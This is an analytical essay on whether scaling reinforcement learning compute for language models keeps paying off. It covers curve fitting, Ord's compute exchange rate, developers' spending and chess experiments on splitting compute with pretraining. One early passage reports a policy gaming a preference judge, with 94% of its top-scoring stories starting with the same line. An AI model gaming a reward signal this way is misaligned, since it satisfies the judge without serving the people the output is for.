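Even a comparison at equal compute would require choosing what to measure. RLHF trains models for human preference and RLVR trains them for correct answers, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. A response can be correct but unpleasant to read, or helpful and well written but contain a mistake.

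The RLHF study combined the two goals by training its reward model on both correctness labels and preferences. Its main results concern reasoning, so they provide less evidence on whether people would keep preferring the model's answers.

Gains in correctness can be just as narrow. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved scores on other maths tests but hardly changed those on programming and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Conversely, the last stage of R1's training greatly improved its chat score but barely changed its mathematics score.

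The scales differ too. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a policy's gains on a fixed test must eventually level off. Preference scores usually compare one model with another and have no such limit. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, whether the models are weak or strong. A model's accuracy can therefore flatten while its Elo score keeps rising.

A rising preference score can also hide a fault that the judge does not penalise. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the stories a policy wrote at its peak score began with the same line.

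## Whether more reinforcement learning compute keeps paying

Khatri and colleagues predicted where their longest training run would level off, but they used an S-shaped formula that always produces a plateau. Other researchers fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no plateau. A developer considering ten times as much reinforcement learning would expect a much larger gain using the line than using the curve. Most published runs are too short to show which is right, and even if performance never levels off, further improvement can become too expensive.

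### Straight lines and S-curves

The straight-line, or *log-linear*, formula is

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $R_0$ is the score before training, $b$ is the slope, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the amount of compute at which the line starts to rise above $R_0$. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The line has no ceiling, but it still describes diminishing returns. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours adds five points, the next five points take another 2,000 GPU-hours and the five after that take 4,000.

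An S-curve is nearly straight around its middle. If $q$ is the share of the possible gain that the policy has already made, the slope of Khatri's curve against the logarithm of compute is

$$(A-R_0)\,B\,q\,(1-q)$$

The product $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 halfway up and 0.21 at both 30% and 70% of the way up, so the slope changes by only about a sixth over that range. A run that stops there gives almost no information about a ceiling.

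Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the study that measured coverage before and after training. They fitted a line and an S-curve to the test scores up to step 200 from their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics alone and one with some programming added. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. The team then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

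The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line than the mixed run, whose scores fell increasingly below it on MATH-500, AIME and ACPBench, a planning test. The mixed run had gained 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME with each doubling of compute, compared with 3.9 for the mathematics run, so it may have been further along the same kind of curve. In both runs, the formulas predicted mathematics scores more reliably than programming and planning scores.

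The ceilings of the fitted S-curves were not reliable. Cheng and colleagues fitted each curve twice, measuring compute first in GPU-hours and then in training steps:

| Training data | Test | Score at step 200 (%) | Ceiling, fitted to GPU-hours (%) | Ceiling, fitted to steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 87.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100 | 100 |
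| Mathematics and programming | MATH-500 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics and programming | AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics and programming | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, changing the unit of compute moved the fitted ceiling by more than 10 points, even though the scores were the same. On AIME, one fitted ceiling was below a score the model had already reached. The ceilings of 100% are the highest value the fit allowed. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, but the data ended at roughly 4,000. Khatri and colleagues had better evidence for their ceilings because their longest runs continued well into the flat part of the curve.

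Cheng and colleagues also explain mathematically why both formulas fit. In their model, training makes the policy more likely to choose a strategy that works. Over a limited range of compute, either formula approximates the resulting rise in reward, and halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof assumes a single training problem and a policy that has stopped getting better at carrying out its strategies. It does not justify extrapolating either formula far beyond the data.

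### Log-linear gains at Meta and Microsoft

Large developers have also reported log-linear growth. In April, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described it in both pass@1 and pass@16 during the reinforcement learning of Muse Spark, a reasoning model that handles text and images. Meta concludes from the rise in pass@16 that training made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse.

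Those scores come from the training data. Meta says accuracy on held-out tasks improved smoothly, but doesn't call the improvement log-linear. Rising pass@16 on training problems is also a weak test of diversity. When Yue and colleagues compared models on held-out problems, some base models overtook the trained ones only after hundreds of attempts per problem.

Meta measured compute in training steps, but the compute each step takes can change during a run. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, steps took more GPU-hours as responses grew longer. Muse Spark's training penalised long thinking, and the model's responses on tests such as AIME became longer, then much shorter, then longer again. A trend that is linear in steps may therefore not be linear in GPU-hours. Meta also did not compare the straight line with a curve that levels off.

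Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain log-linear gains over many thousands of steps. Its curves show pass@1 on the 2025 AIME and a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, so they are closer to a test of generalisation than Meta's training scores. Microsoft also wanted the model to learn its abilities rather than acquire them through distillation, so the gains are less likely to have come from copying a stronger model.

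### Ord's estimate of the slope

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord accepts that such straight lines are probably the middle of an S-curve. He worries that they are not steep enough to make further scaling affordable.

He starts with two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1 in September 2024. One plots accuracy on AIME against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against *inference compute*, which the model uses to answer questions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but a later version shows that each chart covers a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

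The slope for reinforcement learning is therefore about half the slope for inference. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain. Matching the gain from $k$ times as much inference compute takes about $k^2$ times as much reinforcement learning compute. For example, a 100-fold increase in inference compute helps about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

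A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, supports this estimate. As reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold, first in o1 and then in o3, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord also compared the two models at different response lengths. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning, o3 matched o1 using about a third as many tokens.

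Ord compares this with pretraining, where compute grew roughly 100-fold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By his exchange rate between inference and reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation. He finds this consistent with his argument that a single reward carries very little information.

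### How well the estimate holds up

Slopes read from charts are only approximate. In the o1 chart, reinforcement learning added 33 points over two tenfold increases in compute, or 16.5 points for each. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute, rather than 10,000. The o3 chart gives about 7,400. These differences hardly affect Ord's argument over short ranges, but they grow with extrapolation. If the slope is 30 points for inference and 16.5 for reinforcement learning, an improvement the size of a GPT generation takes about 280,000 times as much compute, rather than a million.

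The benchmark evidence is also narrow, because Ord's only training curves for reinforcement learning are OpenAI's on AIME. He has more examples of the inference slope, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. He also notes that GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third as many tokens on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. This would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI had not published the amount.

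A straight line also can't continue for long on a test with a maximum score. From 88%, another tenfold increase in compute at the same slope would take o3 past 100%. But the maximum does not explain why reinforcement learning had the shallower slope, because the o1 chart for reinforcement learning ran from 33% to 66%, where an S-curve between 0% and 100% is steepest.

o3 may also have differed from o1 in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining doesn't explain the gains, but better training methods could explain some of the improvement that Ord attributes to extra compute. In that case, extra compute alone improves performance even less than he estimates. But a developer who keeps improving its training methods can progress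 faster than one would predict from the curve for any single method, as in the comparisons by Khatri and colleagues.

The effects of reinforcement learning and inference are also hard to separate. Ord had compared Sonnet 3.7 with the model it was probably built on, and found that reinforcement learning brought only a modest gain when both wrote responses of the same length. Most of the improvement came from responses about 30 times as long, which the base model could not have used productively. If o1's responses also grew longer during training, its training curve includes the benefit of the extra inference.

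### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Reinforcement learning could still be a bargain despite its shallow slope, because developers started with so little of it. Let $r$ be the compute spent on reinforcement learning divided by the compute spent on pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning then multiplies the total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

The total grows by 9% when $r$ is 0.01 and by a factor of 5.5 when the two stages are equal. It approaches the full factor of ten as $r$ increases further.

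A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by almost as much. xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 processors used for Grok 4 with five data centres as large as the original, and use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

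Ord expected that developers might still increase reinforcement learning compute by 10 or 100 times, which could bring another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5. He thought cheap scaling would then end, and that further gains would depend mostly on longer reasoning at inference, which developers pay for each time someone uses the model.

Whether a tenfold increase is worthwhile also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer uses the increase to get the same quality of answers with a third as many tokens, as Ord's exchange rate implies. This saves two thirds of the compute for running the model. If $r$ is 0.01, the extra training uses 0.09 times the pretraining compute, so it saves more compute than it uses if running the model would otherwise take more than about 0.14 times the pretraining compute. If $r$ is 1, the extra training uses nine times the pretraining compute,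 and the threshold rises to 13.5 times, which only a very popular model might reach.

### What developers did next

By December 2026, according to Lambert, reinforcement learning on balance used more compute than pretraining. He compares three models in GPU-hours, and the formula above gives the effect of another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning |
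|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 0.05 | 1.5 times as much |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 | at least 6.7 times as much |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 | 8.2 times as much |

Lambert's figures for Beam come from Reflection's announcement. Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 processors in less than four weeks, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 of them. The policy generated more than 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines Lab model, is less certain because the lab did not say how many processors it used for pretraining. All three ratios compare processor time, which somewhat overstates reinforcement learning's share of the computation.

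Lambert also reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their compute. In the estimate, pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share of reinforcement learning and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and the estimate covers all of the companies' compute use, so it doesn't give the ratio for any particular model.

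Ord was therefore right that reinforcement learning would soon stop being a minor cost. He had also thought it was already too expensive to scale much further, but developers have been willing to pay much more for it than they did in 2025. Their spending shows that they expect a return, but it doesn't establish that they will get one.

Beam is not strong evidence of a high return. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, and ranked 11th of the 12 models with downloadable weights on its list. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam also trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The ranking also depends on Beam's pretraining, so it doesn't show that the reinforcement learning was wasted. Reflection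 mainly promotes Beam as finishing tasks with far fewer tokens than other models its size. If reinforcement learning produced that saving, it is the kind of return that Ord's exchange rate describes.

Overall progress has been fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and has found that the length of task a model completes half the time doubles within months. Unlike accuracy on AIME, this measure has no maximum. But successive models differ in their pretraining, their training methods and how much they reason before answering, so the trend does not show how much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis credits reinforcement learning with most of OpenAI's gains over 18 months, but says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also gained a lot from scaling up pretraining.

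### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer who gains too little from extra reinforcement learning could use the compute to train a better base model instead. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in chess, where pretraining and reinforcement learning took little enough compute to repeat many times.

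The team pretrained small language models to predict the next move in records of human chess games. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The experiments covered 36 combinations of model size, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and amount of pretraining data.

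Most of these runs stopped before levelling off, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted the line. Its height depended mainly on the pretraining loss. Its slope depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens and, to a lesser extent, on model size. The combined law for pass@1 is

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

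$$f(L) = a_0 + a_1 e^{-a_2 L}, \qquad g(N,T) = b_0 + b_1\log_{10}T + b_2\log_{10}N$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The other letters are fitted constants.

A lower pretraining loss therefore raises the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and more pretraining data makes the score rise faster. Using ten times as many pretraining tokens increased the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning by about 1.7 points. Tan and colleagues had found that model size has a similar effect in mathematics. If the same is true of frontier models, the slope Ord measured may apply only to OpenAI's base model at the time, and a better base model could make further reinforcement learning more worthwhile.

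Only the runs with the smallest model went far enough to fit an S-curve. The curves' ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and versions of the model with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. This is direct evidence that better pretraining can raise the level at which reinforcement learning saturates.

#### The best split

For each total compute budget, Shen and colleagues looked for the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning that gave the highest pass@1. With a small budget, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak starting model. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% in the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model. When the team used the law to choose the model size as well, the share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was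 best to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best.

The share rises because the returns from pretraining shrink as the loss approaches its minimum. The fitted law may exaggerate the rise because its straight line never levels off, but the measured runs alone show the same trend. A fairly wide range of splits gave almost the same score, so the exact percentages are not very important.

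The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on the goal. For the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it, while more pretraining often raised it. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made some correct moves likely that had been very unlikely before, but it also raised the probability of some wrong ones.

#### Limits of the chess results

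The law becomes less accurate for larger models. Shen and colleagues tested this by predicting the runs at each model size from the runs at the other sizes. The typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 points for the largest. Beam has more than 700 times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the best split. The models used only 81 different tokens, and every puzzle had a single correct solution. Pretraining loss also fell much faster with additional data than it does for language models (a fitted exponent of 0.68, compared with about 0.28). The best split depends on how quickly the returns from pretraining shrink, so the percentages for language could be very different from those for chess. Shen and colleagues say their numbers are not predictions for language models.

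They did find the same two patterns in a language model with about a billion parameters, which they trained on mathematical text. Versions pretrained on more tokens, from 10 billion to 200 billion, scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. The team used only one model size and did not look for the best split.

Reinforcement learning's share of training has recently increased, as the chess law predicts, but to a much higher level than the law recommends. It took at least 63% of the processor time for training Beam, more than twice the highest share that the fitted law recommends. Part of the gap arises because Shen and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, while Lambert counted processor time.
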